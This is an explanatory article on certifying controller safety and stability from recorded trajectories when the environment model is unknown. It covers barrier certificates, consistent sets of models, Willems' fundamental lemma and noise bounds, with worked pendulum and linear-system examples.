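# Certifying AI Controller Safety from Trajectory Data When the Environment Model Is Unknown

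## What does it mean to certify a controller from recorded trajectories?

A controller is a rule that chooses a system's inputs from measurements of its state. Thermostats, autopilots and neural networks that move robot arms are all controllers. Engineers traditionally prove a controller safe by analysing a mathematical model of the system it acts on, which is called the environment or, in control theory, the plant. Sometimes no such model exists, or the available one is too crude or too complicated to support a proof.

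Data-driven certification uses recorded trajectories in place of a model of the environment. An engineer logs how the environment responds to a finite series of inputs, then uses the log to prove that the controller will keep the environment stable or out of unsafe states. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys this literature, which already runs to a few hundred articles. The guarantee also covers situations that never occurred in the log, so every such proof needs assumptions as well as data. Methods differ greatly in how much they rely on each.

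### The control loop

In discrete time, the loop between environment and controller consists of two equations:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

u(t) = π(x(t))

The state x(t) is the list of numbers that describes the environment at step t. The controller π reads the state and applies the input u(t), while w(t) is a disturbance that nobody controls. The function f maps the state, input and disturbance to the next state. A trajectory is a time-ordered record of inputs and resulting states. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same loop. Certification from data addresses the case where f is unknown.

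One example is a pendulum balanced upside down on a motor. Its state consists of its tilt from upright and the speed at which the tilt changes. The input is the motor's torque, and a draught of air is a disturbance. Gravity, friction and the pendulum's length and mass determine f. In *Safety Embedded Adaptive Control Using Barrier States* (2025), the pendulum weighs 1 kg and is 2 m long, and the controller must keep the tilt within a limit although the strengths of gravity and friction are unknown. A version that did not account for these unknowns exceeded the limit.

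An engineer might want to prove several things about the pendulum. *Stability* means that a pendulum starting close to upright stays close to upright; if it also eventually settles upright, it is asymptotically stable. *Invariance* means that every trajectory starting in a given set of states stays in that set forever; such a set is called forward invariant. *Avoidance* means that no trajectory from a given set of starting states ever enters a given set of unsafe states, such as tilts beyond half a radian (about 29 degrees).

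A state can satisfy every constraint now and still make a later violation unavoidable, as Schoellig and colleagues point out. For example, a pendulum tilted by 0.45 radians and falling fast is within a limit of 0.5, but no motor of ordinary strength can keep it there. A safety proof therefore has to find an invariant set, one the system never leaves once inside, that lies wholly within the constraints.

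### How a proof works when the model is known

Checking every trajectory is impossible because there are infinitely many and each goes on forever. Standard proofs instead use a condition that can be checked on single steps.

Stability is proved with a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state an energy-like number that is zero at the target state and grows with distance from it. If V never increases from one step to the next in some region around the target, the target is stable. If V also falls at every step by an amount that grows with the distance, the state converges to the target. For example, a pendulum swinging with friction keeps losing energy until it comes to rest at the bottom.

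For avoidance the tool is a barrier certificate B, also a function of the state. In the form that Samari and colleagues give, without disturbances, it has to meet these conditions for some pair of numbers η < γ:

- B(x) ≤ η at every starting state
- B(x) ≥ γ at every unsafe state
- B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ B(x) at every state

A trajectory starts with B at or below η, and no step can raise B. B is at least γ in every unsafe state, and γ is greater than η, so the trajectory never becomes unsafe. A weaker condition lets B rise by up to c per step, but it guarantees safety only while the number of steps is less than (γ − η)/c. For nonlinear environments, failing to find a barrier certificate does not show that the controller is unsafe.

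Both tools depend on f, because checking that V or B does not increase requires knowing the next state from every state, not only from the recorded ones.

### From one model to a set of models

When the model is unknown, the engineer can instead run the same check on every environment that could have produced the recorded data. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023) sets out the logic, which goes back to *Data informativity* (2019). The engineer first fixes a model class, a family of environments assumed to include the real one. The consistent set contains every environment in that class that could have produced the data. The data can't distinguish the real environment from the others in this set, so they establish a property only if every environment in the set has it. To design a controller, the engineer must find a single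 one that works for the whole set.

This can succeed even when the set is infinite. In one of their examples the real environment has two state components and is unstable:

x₁(t+1) = 1.5x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₁(t) + 0.5x₂(t)

The engineer knows that the environment is linear, with two state components and one input, and that the measurements contain no noise. The record holds two transitions. From the state (1, 0) the input −1 led to (0.5, 1), and from there the input −1 led to (−0.25, 1). Two transitions cannot pin down six unknown coefficients. The consistent set consists of all environments of the form

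x₁(t+1) = 1.5x₁ + u + a(x₁ + 0.5x₂ + u)

x₂(t+1) = x₁ + 0.5x₂ + b(x₁ + 0.5x₂ + u)

for any numbers a and b whatever. The expression x₁ + 0.5x₂ + u was zero at both recorded steps, which is why the data leave a and b free. Now choose the controller u = −x₁ − 0.5x₂. It holds the same expression at zero forever, so a and b drop out, and every member of the set behaves identically under control: x₁ becomes 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, and x₂ becomes x₁ + 0.5x₂.

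A certificate for that common behaviour is easy to find by hand. Let V = 2x₁² + x₂². Substituting the controlled equations gives 1.5x₁² + 0.75x₂², so V shrinks by a quarter at each step, whichever environment is the real one. The same function serves as a barrier certificate. If the starting states are those with V ≤ 2 and the unsafe states are those with |x₁| ≥ 2, then V is at least 8 at every unsafe state, and no trajectory from the starting states reaches one. This proves stability and safety without identifying the environment, using two recorded transitions and the engineer's assumptions that the system is linear, has no noise and has a known number of state components.

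Other records are not enough to certify a controller. van Waarde and colleagues also consider an environment with one state component, x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t), and a single recorded transition from 0 to 1 under the input 1. Because the starting state was zero, this transition is consistent with every value of a. For each value of a, some controller of the form u = Kx stabilises the environment, but a = 1 requires K between −2 and 0, while a = −1 requires K between 0 and 2, so no single controller stabilises both.

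A property can therefore hold for every member of the consistent set, for none, or for only some, a distinction emphasised in *Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Only the third case calls for more data. In one of the paper's examples, which has three state components, the recorded data already show that the input can never influence the first component. Further experiments could not overturn that finding, because they only remove members from the set. In another example, a single transition leaves open whether the input can steer the state at will, and two more transitions from the same trajectory establish that it can. Valid prior knowledge, such as knowing that two parts of a network have no direct connection, also shrinks the set.

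Proving a property straight from the data like this is the *direct* route. The *indirect* route identifies a model that fits the data, bounds the model's error, and then certifies the controller against the model and everything within the error bound. *Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy* (2020) takes the first two steps for linear environments, with a one-step-ahead model and a bound on its simulation error. Samari and colleagues favour direct methods for nonlinear environments because the gap between the identified model and the real environment is hard to quantify. Van Waarde and colleagues doubt that the distinction is fundamental and argue persuasively that one can always describe the consistent set as a model plus the uncertainty around it. Either route fails if the real environment lies outside the set that the proof covers.

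### Why data alone prove nothing

In each of these examples, the engineer assumed that the environment was linear. Without a restriction like this, the set of environments consistent with the recorded trajectories is so large that it always includes one where the controller is unsafe.

For simplicity, suppose the state is a single number x, the tilt in radians, the controller is already part of the loop, and a tilt of 0.5 or more is unsafe. The pendulum starts at 0.4, and the recorded tilts are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, halving each time. The function f(x) = 0.5x fits this record. So does g, which equals f except between 0.2 and 0.4, where it has an added hump: g(x) = 0.5x + 0.5 sin²(5π(x − 0.2)).

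| Tilt now | In the record? | Next tilt under f | Next tilt under g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | yes | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.35 | no | 0.175 | 0.425 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.150 | 0.650 (unsafe) |
| 0.25 | no | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.20 | yes | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 | yes | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Every start between 0 and 0.4 is safe under f, but under g a start at 0.3 leads to a fall one step later. The two functions agree at every recorded point, and they would still agree no matter how long this recording ran. Recording a start at 0.3 would rule out g, but another function with a narrower hump would fit the data, with its hump in one of the remaining gaps between recorded points.

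*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise in a theorem about fixed sequences of inputs. Suppose the sequence takes the environment through a region with no recorded transitions. Adding a smooth hump of height a to the dynamics in that region, or subtracting it, gives two environments that produce identical data. Any deterministic certification procedure therefore gives the same answer for both, yet one step after the hump their states lie 2a apart. A guarantee that covers both must allow for that distance. Since a can be arbitrarily large, the procedure must either give no guarantee or return a set of possible states of unlimited width. The no-free-lunch theorem in statistics is a related result. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that a classifier that has seen some number of points has no finite-sample guarantee unless one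 knows how many points there are in all.

The engineer can use the same data to reject the missing assumption, but not to confirm it. Suppose the engineer assumes a limit on the slope of the unknown function, known as a Lipschitz constant. A limit of 1 would exclude g, whose slope reaches about 8.4, and would keep the next tilt at or below 0.25 from any start between 0.2 and 0.4. But every pair of recorded points lies on a line of slope 0.5, so the data contradict any limit below 0.5 and are compatible with every limit above it, including those high enough to allow g. The field's vocabulary can be misleading here. *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* (2019) calls prior assumptions "validated" as soon as at least one function satisfies both them and the data, even though the assumptions may still be false.

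Huang and colleagues gave their own certification method a slope limit that was too low by a factor of about 32. The recorded samples did not contradict this limit, and the method issued a certificate, but the trajectory ran into the obstacle. When they halved the limit again, the consistency check caught the error in only 9 of 140 conditions.

Samari and colleagues sort the assumptions that close the gap into three families:

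- **Known structure.** The engineer knows the form of f, for example that it is linear or combines functions from a known list, so that one trajectory can determine what remains, provided its inputs varied enough (a condition called persistency of excitation).
- **Smoothness.** A valid Lipschitz constant carries a conclusion from each recorded point to its neighbours, at the price of a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the space to be covered.
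- **Random sampling.** If the recorded cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution, they limit how often further draws from that distribution can violate the condition.

Measurement errors and disturbances in the record call for a further assumption, usually a bound on their size.

### Certificates, tests and degrees of certainty

A certificate covers a whole set of cases, including ones nobody has tested, as long as its assumptions hold, while a passed test covers only the cases that were tried. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) compares the two on an inverted pendulum with known dynamics and random disturbances. The pendulum stayed safe in 91% of 500 simulated runs from the upright position, which gives an estimate of the probability of safety from that starting point only. The certificate gives a cautious lower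 bound on the probability of safety, which is derived from the equations and does not depend on the results of the 500 runs.

The difference matters most when the certificate is learned. In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on 1,000 sampled states to act as a barrier certificate. They then passed it to a solver, a program that searches the entire state space for a violation, and the solver found one. After they added 20 points near the violation and retrained the network, the solver found none, so only the retrained network is a certificate. That certificate also rests on an assumption. The solver needs equations for the dynamics, and Wooding and colleagues reconstructed them from a noise-free trajectory of length 7 and a list of six functions that they assumed contained every term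 in the real dynamics.

Certificates also differ in how certain their conclusions are. Under a deterministic guarantee, the controlled environment never enters the unsafe set if the assumptions are true. Other guarantees involve probability, and Samari and colleagues distinguish two easily confused sources of it. The first is randomness in the environment. For example, a certificate may guarantee that gusts of wind topple a pendulum in at most 5% of runs. The second is random sampling of the data. The sample may be unrepresentative, so the conclusion holds only with a stated confidence, even if the environment contains no randomness.

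Many sampling methods also tolerate a small share of violations. A typical result is 99.999% confidence that the safety condition fails on at most 1% of states, weighted by how often the sampling would draw them. That confidence applies to the sampling procedure and does not make a pendulum that starts within the 1% any safer. If the environment is deterministic and one of those states leads to a fall, the pendulum will fall every time it starts there.

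## When does one trajectory reveal enough about a linear environment?

The two-transition proof above worked because the engineer assumed a linear environment without disturbances:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

The state has n components, the input has m, and A and B are unknown constant matrices. An engineer can arrange T recorded transitions in three matrices with one column per transition. X holds the states before each transition, U holds the inputs applied, and X⁺ holds the states that followed. The same equation holds for every column, so X⁺ = AX + BU.

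When X is stacked on top of U, each column of the resulting matrix contains a state and the input applied in that state. *Data informativity* proves that the record determines A and B if and only if this matrix has rank n + m. This means it has n + m linearly independent columns, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

An engineer who measures the whole state can compute this rank after any experiment. But before the experiment, the engineer has to choose inputs that will produce the right rank, without being able to predict how the environment will respond.

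### Hankel matrices and persistency of excitation

Some inputs are plainly unsuitable. A constant torque can leave a pendulum resting at an equilibrium, in which case every column of the record is the same. The inputs have to vary, and control theorists measure how much they vary with a Hankel matrix. For a sequence of T inputs, the Hankel matrix of depth k contains every run of k consecutive inputs as a column:

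```
H_k(u) =   u(0)     u(1)    ...   u(T-k)
           u(1)     u(2)    ...   u(T-k+1)
           ...
           u(k-1)   u(k)    ...   u(T-1)
```

The sequence is *persistently exciting of order k* if this matrix has full row rank, which is mk when there are m inputs. For a single input, this means that no fixed linear relation links k consecutive values throughout the record. A constant input has order 1, because each value equals the one before. A sine wave has order 2, because each value is a fixed linear combination of the previous two. *A note on input signal generators* (Yang and Lee, 2026) lists two standard ways to reach a higher order. A sum of sine waves with different frequencies has order equal to twice the number of frequencies. A sequence of T random values almost surely has the highest order possible for its length, about T/2.

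A single pulse also works. The sequence 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 has order 3 because the rows of its depth-3 Hankel matrix, (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), are linearly independent.

### The fundamental lemma

Jan Willems and co-authors proved in 2005 that sufficiently exciting inputs reveal everything about how a linear environment responds. Their theorem, now called the fundamental lemma, also covers sensors that measure only an output y(t) = Cx(t) + Du(t) instead of the whole state. It has four conditions on the environment:

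- It is linear.
- It does not change over time.
- It is controllable, meaning that suitable inputs can steer it from any state to any other.
- It has at most n state components, where n is a number the engineer knows.

Suppose the recorded input is persistently exciting of order n + L. Then an L-step sequence of inputs ū and outputs ȳ is a possible trajectory of the environment if and only if some vector of weights g satisfies

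H_L(u)g = ū and H_L(y)g = ȳ.

In other words, the L-step windows of one recording generate every L-step trajectory, including those from starting states that never occurred.

In a linear environment, any weighted sum of trajectories is also a trajectory. Because the environment does not change over time, this holds even for windows recorded at different moments, and it requires no excitation. Excitation and controllability guarantee the converse, that every trajectory of the same length is a weighted sum of the recorded windows. The mL input values and the n components of the starting state can all vary independently, so the recorded windows have to span mL + n directions. The input needs excitation of order n + L, rather than L, because it also has to move the state in n directions.

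The environment from the previous section, with x₁(t+1) = 1.5x₁ + u and x₂(t+1) = x₁ + 0.5x₂, illustrates the lemma. An engineer who does not know these coefficients starts the environment at rest and applies the pulse.

| Step t | x₁(t) | x₂(t) | u(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2 | |

The engineer now wants to know where the state (0, 1) leads when the input is zero. The record does not include that state, but it includes (1, 0) and (1.5, 1), each with a zero input, and (0, 1) = (1.5, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 0). Combining the successors of the two recorded states in the same way gives (2.25, 2) − 1.5 × (1.5, 1) = (0, 0.5), which matches the true equations.

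The lemma also sets a minimum length for the experiment. The Hankel matrix of depth n + L has m(n + L) rows and T − (n + L) + 1 columns, and a matrix with fewer columns than rows cannot have full row rank. The recording must therefore satisfy

T ≥ (n + L)(m + 1) − 1.

With two states, one input and L = 1, the minimum is 5 samples, the length of the pulse experiment. In *Formulas for Data-driven Control*, De Persis and Tesi (2019) use 15 random samples for an unstable chemical reactor with four states and two inputs, which needs at least 14. Longer windows need more samples. Schoellig and colleagues use the lemma in place of a model to drive a simulated car on flat ground, planning 20 steps ahead and matching the last 4. The car has two states and one input, so the minimum is 51. With far fewer samples, the planning problem had no solution. Once the record reached 51 samples, the car behaved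 as it did under a planner with the exact model, and longer records brought no improvement.

For L = 1, the formula gives nm + n + m transitions, although n + m independent columns are enough to identify A and B. The extra nm transitions are needed because all the inputs are fixed in advance. An engineer who chooses each input after seeing the previous response can often use fewer transitions.

Known structure can also shorten the experiment. *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (Yu, Talebi and colleagues, 2021) considers environments made of identical copies of one subsystem, such as a fleet of identical vehicles. The required order of excitation then depends on the number of states in one vehicle, not the whole fleet. For 20 vehicles with four states each, it falls from 80 + L to 4 + L.

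A single long run is impractical in an unstable environment. In the example above, x₁ grows by a factor of 1.5 per step without control, or about ten-million-fold in 40 steps. Schoellig and colleagues describe an extension of the lemma that places several short runs side by side, as long as their inputs are collectively exciting.

### Do less exciting inputs ever work?

In some environments, an input can be sufficient without meeting the conditions of Willems' fundamental lemma. *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* (Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel, 2025) gives an example with two states where the input 1, 0, 0 reveals the complete one-step relation between input and output from every starting state. The lemma requires persistent excitation of order 3, which takes at least five samples. But the paper also proves that an input reveals the L-step relation for every controllable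 environment with n states, from every starting state, if and only if it is persistently exciting of order n + L. For any other input, it constructs a controllable environment and a starting state for which the recorded data are insufficient.

In the running example, whether the input 1, 0, 0 identifies the environment depends on the starting state. From (0, 0), it produces three independent columns, so three transitions are enough. From (−2/3, 4/3), the first input brings the state to (0, 0), where it stays, so only the first transition is useful and the other two contain only zeros. The input fails only from starting states on the lines x₁ = −2/3 and x₂ = x₁ + 2. A randomly chosen start almost surely lies on neither, but an engineer who does not know A and B cannot work out where the lines are.

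Yang and Lee show that this pattern is typical for environments with one input and one output. The lemma requires a signal with at least ten frequencies and a constant to recover the behaviour of an environment with ten states. But five frequencies and a constant are enough for almost all environments and almost all starting states, and the minimum recording length falls from 41 samples to 31.

A result that holds for "almost all" environments may fail for the one the engineer has to certify. This hardly matters if the engineer can compute the rank after the experiment, because a short record that passes the rank check is as good as a long one. The guarantee from persistency of excitation is worth the extra samples mainly when nobody can check the rank.

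### Evaluating a controller without running it

Once the matrix formed by stacking X on U has rank n + m, the recorded trajectory is enough to evaluate any linear controller u = Kx, including one that has never been used. De Persis and Tesi derive the formula for this evaluation in three steps.

1. Under the controller, the environment follows x(t+1) = (A + BK)x(t). The controller is stabilising if every eigenvalue of A + BK has modulus below 1.
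2. Because of the rank condition, some matrix G satisfies XG = I and UG = K, where I is the identity matrix. Each column of G gives the weights that combine recorded transitions into one that starts from a unit state and has the input that K would choose there.
3. Multiplying X⁺ = AX + BU by G gives X⁺G = AXG + BUG = A + BK.

The matrix X⁺G uses only recorded states and weights computed from the record. Take the gain K = (−1, −0.5) and the pulse experiment, in which no controller was running. To find the first column of A + BK, the engineer needs a transition from (1, 0) with input −1. The engineer can get it by subtracting the transition from (0, 0) with input 1 from the transition from (1, 0) with input 0. Its outcome is (1.5, 1) − (1, 0) = (0.5, 1). The same method gives the second column, (−0.5, 0.5). The resulting matrix has eigenvalues 0.5 ± 0.71i, whose modulus of about 0.87 is below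 1, so this controller would stabilise the environment.

### Stabilising can need less data than identifying

The rank condition n + m makes A and B computable, so one might suspect that a direct proof from data is just identification in disguise. De Persis and Tesi concede that their open-loop formula is equivalent to a least-squares estimate of the model. *Data informativity* shows that stabilisation really can require less. A record certifies some linear controller if and only if two things hold:

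- X has rank n, so that there is at least one matrix X† (a right inverse) with XX† = I.
- For some choice of X†, all eigenvalues of X⁺X† have modulus below 1.

The certified gain is then K = UX†. With this gain, every member of the consistent set has the same closed-loop matrix, because A + BK = (AX + BU)X† = X⁺X†.

The two-transition record from the previous section meets both conditions. X has columns (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), X⁺ has columns (0.5, 1) and (−0.25, 1), and both inputs are −1. Since X is square, its only right inverse is the ordinary inverse. Multiplying U by this inverse gives the gain found by hand earlier, K = (−1, −0.5), and multiplying X⁺ by it gives the same closed-loop matrix as in the pulse experiment, with eigenvalues of modulus about 0.87. But X stacked on U has three rows and only two columns, so its rank cannot be 3, and a method that must first identify A and B could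 not find this controller from this record.

When the record has more than n transitions, X has many right inverses, and only some of them may give a stable result. Finding one that does reduces to solving a linear matrix inequality, a convex condition that standard software can check efficiently. The inequality requires a matrix Θ such that XΘ is symmetric and the block matrix with rows (XΘ, X⁺Θ) and ((X⁺Θ)ᵀ, XΘ) is positive definite. Given such a Θ, K = UΘ(XΘ)⁻¹ is a certified gain, and xᵀ(XΘ)⁻¹x is a Lyapunov function for the controlled environment. De Persis and Tesi derived this inequality for records of rank n + m and used it to stabilise the reactor from their 15 samples. *Data informativity* proves that it remains valid without the rank condition. For the two-transition record, one solution gives the Lyapunov function x₁² + 0.5x₂², half the function V found by hand in the previous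 section.

How much data an engineer needs therefore depends on the question. These are the conditions that *Data informativity* gives for noise-free records of inputs and states:

| Question | Condition on the record | Does it determine A and B? |
|---|---|---|
| What are A and B? | X stacked on U has rank n + m | Yes |
| Can the inputs steer the state anywhere? | X⁺ − λX has rank n for every complex number λ | Not necessarily |
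| Which linear controller is certain to stabilise the environment? | X has rank n, and X⁺X† is stable for some right inverse X† | Not necessarily |
| Which controller minimises a quadratic cost? | Essentially the same as for identifying A and B | Essentially yes |

A trajectory can be enough to prove that the environment is controllable without being enough to find a controller guaranteed to stabilise it. Suppose the inputs 1 and 0 take the state from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (0, 1). Every environment consistent with this record is controllable, but X has rank 1, so the record is not enough to certify any stabilising gain.

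### Logs made under one fixed controller

Both inputs in the two-transition record are exactly those the certified controller would have applied. The record is therefore closed-loop data, the kind any system produces when it runs under its usual controller.

If every recorded input is K₀x(t) for one fixed gain K₀, then U = K₀X, so each row of U is a weighted sum of the rows of X. Stacking U under X therefore adds nothing to the rank, which stays at n or below. Recording more transitions with the same gain does not fix this rank deficiency.

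The log can still certify K₀ itself if the states span all n directions and the observed closed loop is stable. It cannot certify any other linear gain, because a record can certify only gains of the form UX†, and here UX† = K₀XX† = K₀.

This restriction reflects real ignorance about the environment. Suppose the engineer replaces the certified controller with u = −1.5x₁. In the real environment this is an improvement: the eigenvalues become 0 and 0.5, so the state settles faster. But the log is equally consistent with an environment where

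x₁(t+1) = 3.5x₁ + x₂ + 3u

and x₂ evolves as before. There the new controller gives x₁(t+1) = −x₁ + x₂, the closed loop has an eigenvalue of −1.5, and the state grows by half at each step. The old controller behaves identically in both environments.

Even very small changes to the gain cannot be certified, but only because the assumptions allow extreme environments. For example, changing the gain from (−1, −0.5) to (−1.01, −0.5) is unsafe in an environment that is consistent with the log but in which the input affects x₁ with a coefficient of −300 instead of 1. An engineer who can rule out such a strong effect may be able to certify the small change, but that knowledge must come from somewhere other than the log.

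Knowing B exactly removes the problem. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) shows that identification then only requires X to have rank n, even if the inputs depend linearly on the states. The engineer can get the closed-loop matrix under K₀ from the log, then add B(K − K₀) to obtain the matrix under any other gain K. This is realistic when the engineer has a good model of the motor but not of its load.

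Otherwise, someone has to depart from the fixed controller. One departure can be enough. At the last recorded state, (−0.25, 1), the controller would apply −0.25. If the engineer applies 0 instead, the next state is (−0.375, 0.25), and this third transition settles every coefficient of A and B. Two general methods build on the same idea:

- **Switching controllers.** Battistelli and Tesi (2015), in *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems*, show that switching among a finite number of fixed linear controllers generically makes the unknown parameters identifiable. Each controller can be one that performs acceptably, at least under nominal conditions.
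- **Adding a known signal.** The engineer adds a varying signal to the controller's output. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses such a signal to remove the bias that arises when noise passes through the controller and back into the inputs.

Both require inputs that the trusted controller would not have chosen, which can be dangerous on a real system. Some kinds of feedback hide less of the environment. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived exact conditions for identifying a process with one input and one output under fixed linear feedback and no external signal. A controller that also uses past measurements can, if it is complex enough, leave the environment identifiable as long as noise keeps disturbing the system, but the trajectory may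 have to be very long.

### Which conditions can the data check?

When the sensors measure the whole state, the engineer can compute every rank in this section directly from the record. If X stacked on U has rank n + m, persistency of excitation and controllability no longer matter, because they were needed only to guarantee that rank in advance. De Persis and Tesi note that the engineer cannot test this condition directly when the sensors measure only outputs. The engineer can instead check that the input and output Hankel matrices stacked together have rank mL + n for a long enough window length L, but this test requires knowing n.

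**Controllability.** The engineer can also test controllability from measured states, using the condition in the table. Without it, the recording can miss part of the environment's dynamics. Suppose a third state component follows x₃(t+1) = cx₃(t), is unaffected by the input, and starts at zero. It stays at zero throughout the recording, so no input reveals c. If c is 2, the slightest disturbance to x₃ after deployment makes it grow without limit. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) examines which part of a system a single experiment can still identify when no choice of input can tell two linear systems apart. Yu and colleagues show that the lemma still holds in part without controllability. The recorded windows generate the trajectories that start in directions the inputs can reach, directions the recorded starting states add, and directions that never affect the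 outputs, as well as every later segment of the same run. Starting the recording with a nonzero x₃ would therefore reveal c.

A finite record of inputs and outputs gives a lower limit on the environment's number of states but never an upper one. *Beyond the fundamental lemma* (Camlibel and Rapisarda, 2024) proves that for any such record, some linear system explains it, and computes the smallest number of states such a system needs. In the paper's example, where the real system has three states, two inputs and two outputs, this minimum is 0 after one sample, 1 after two, 2 after three to five, and 3 from the sixth on. After five samples, a two-state model would fit the record perfectly, and an engineer could not tell from the record that the real system has a third state.

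An assumed upper bound on the number of state variables closes this gap. Camlibel and Rapisarda identify the system from 14 samples given that it has at most four state variables, whereas the fundamental lemma would require 23 samples. Without a bound, we can't predict anything from linearity alone, because a linear system with enough state variables can store the whole recorded output in its initial state and replay it regardless of the input.

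When sensors measure the state directly, the equivalent assumption is that they cover all of it. For example, a motor that responds with a lag adds a state component that is missing from a log of tilt and tilt rate.

The assumptions that the environment is linear and constant over time can be tested only with more data than is needed to compute the closed-loop matrix. In the two-transition record, X is invertible, so some linear environment would have fitted the data whatever the last state had been. That record is therefore no evidence for linearity, and the certificate simply assumes it. If the assumptions hold, each additional transition under the same controller must agree with the matrix already computed, so a mismatch would refute them. Agreement supports them only for the states visited and the period recorded. When Schoellig and colleagues moved their simulated car to bumpy ground,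 where the environment is no longer linear, and added measurement noise, the planner needed more data and still left an error.

The rank test is pass or fail, so it doesn't measure differences in data quality. A pulse of size 0.001 gives the same rank as a pulse of size 1. Berberich, Iannelli and colleagues (2022), in *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications*, replace the rank test with a measure of how strongly the data excite each direction, based on the product H_L(u)H_L(u)ᵀ. Their bounds show that the data most strongly excite the directions in which the inputs easily move the state. Weak excitation is not a problem in exact arithmetic, but with measurement noise, an error of 0.001 can be as large as the response to the small pulse, and the computed rank may then reflect the noise instead of the environment.

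## What does a certificate assume about noise?

The proofs for linear environments above used records without noise. A real record also contains disturbances that nobody measured, and these can leave even a single number in doubt. Suppose an engineer knows that

x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where the state is one number, a is unknown and w is the disturbance. The record holds one transition: from x = 1, the input 0 led to 1.2. This establishes only that a + w = 1.2, so if w can be anything, a can be anything too.

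The engineer therefore has to assume a noise bound. If |w| ≤ 0.1, then a lies between 1.1 and 1.3. For every a in this range, the controller u = −0.4x multiplies the state by a factor between 0.7 and 0.9 at each step, so the engineer can certify it. But if the disturbance was really −0.4, then a = 1.6, and the state grows by 20% at each step under the same controller. The proof is still correct, but it only covers environments where a is between 1.1 and 1.3.

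| Assumed limit on the size of w | Consistent values of a | Certified gains K in u = Kx |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | −2.2 to −0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1.3 | −2.1 to −0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.6 | −1.8 to −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 | −1.3 to −1.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 2.2 | none |

A cautious bound is less likely to exclude the real environment, but it leaves fewer controllers to choose from. *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation* (2025) describes this trade-off and lists sensor specifications, earlier experiments and known limits on disturbances as the usual sources of noise bounds. The gain also matters. The controller u = −0.4x fails if the disturbance was −0.2 or lower, whereas u = −1.2x works for any disturbance smaller than 1.

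These certificates concern stability, which describes how the state behaves once disturbances stop. If disturbances of up to 0.1 continue and the controller multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step, the state can keep moving up to a distance of 1 from zero. A proof that the state avoids an unsafe set therefore needs two noise bounds, one for the recorded data and one for operation after deployment.

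### From a noise bound to a consistent set

With several state components, the record satisfies X⁺ = AX + BU + W, where the unknown matrix W has one column of disturbances per transition. van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi (2020), in *From noisy data to feedback controllers*, assume a quadratic bound on W. Its simplest form is

WWᵀ ≤ Φ

for some known matrix Φ. Between symmetric matrices, the inequality means that Φ − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. The product WWᵀ adds up w(t)w(t)ᵀ over all steps, so this is a limit on the total energy of the disturbances. Other quadratic bounds limit the sample covariance, or express the knowledge that disturbances enter only some of the state components. None of them involves probabilities.

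The engineer never sees W, but each candidate pair of matrices A and B implies a particular W, namely X⁺ − AX − BU. The consistent set contains exactly the pairs for which this implied noise respects the bound:

(X⁺ − AX − BU)(X⁺ − AX − BU)ᵀ ≤ Φ

This set is an ellipsoid if X stacked on U has rank n + m, which is also the condition for identification without noise. Otherwise the set is unbounded in some directions. *Robust targeted exploration for systems with non-stochastic disturbances* (2024) points out that the centre of the ellipsoid is the least-squares estimate, the pair that fits the record with the smallest total squared error.

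van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi give a small example in which the effect of the input is unknown as well: x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t). The real a and b are both 1, and the engineer assumes a total noise energy of at most 1. The record holds three transitions:

- from 0 to 0 under the input −0.5
- from 0 to 1 under the input 0.5
- from 1 to 0 under the input −1.5

The inequality for the consistent set then simplifies to

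(a − 1.5b)² ≤ b(2 − b)/2

This leaves both coefficients very uncertain, with b anywhere from 0 to 2 and a anywhere from about −0.16 to 3.16. Yet the controller u = −1.5x stabilises every environment in the set. It multiplies the state by a − 1.5b, which stays between about −0.71 and 0.71 because the right-hand side is never more than 0.5.

The controller works because the errors in a and b are linked. An engineer who kept only the two separate ranges would have to allow for a = 3 and b = 0.1, where the state nearly triples at each step. *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation* cites this loss of information as a reason to prefer the direct route over an identified model with a single error bound.

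### The matrix S-lemma

For larger environments, the engineer needs a systematic way to find a gain K and a positive definite matrix P such that

P − (A + BK)P(A + BK)ᵀ > 0

for every pair (A, B) in the consistent set. The function xᵀP⁻¹x is then a Lyapunov function for all of these environments. This amounts to infinitely many conditions, one per environment. But the noise inequality and the Lyapunov inequality are both quadratic in A and B, so the task is to find out when one quadratic inequality implies another.

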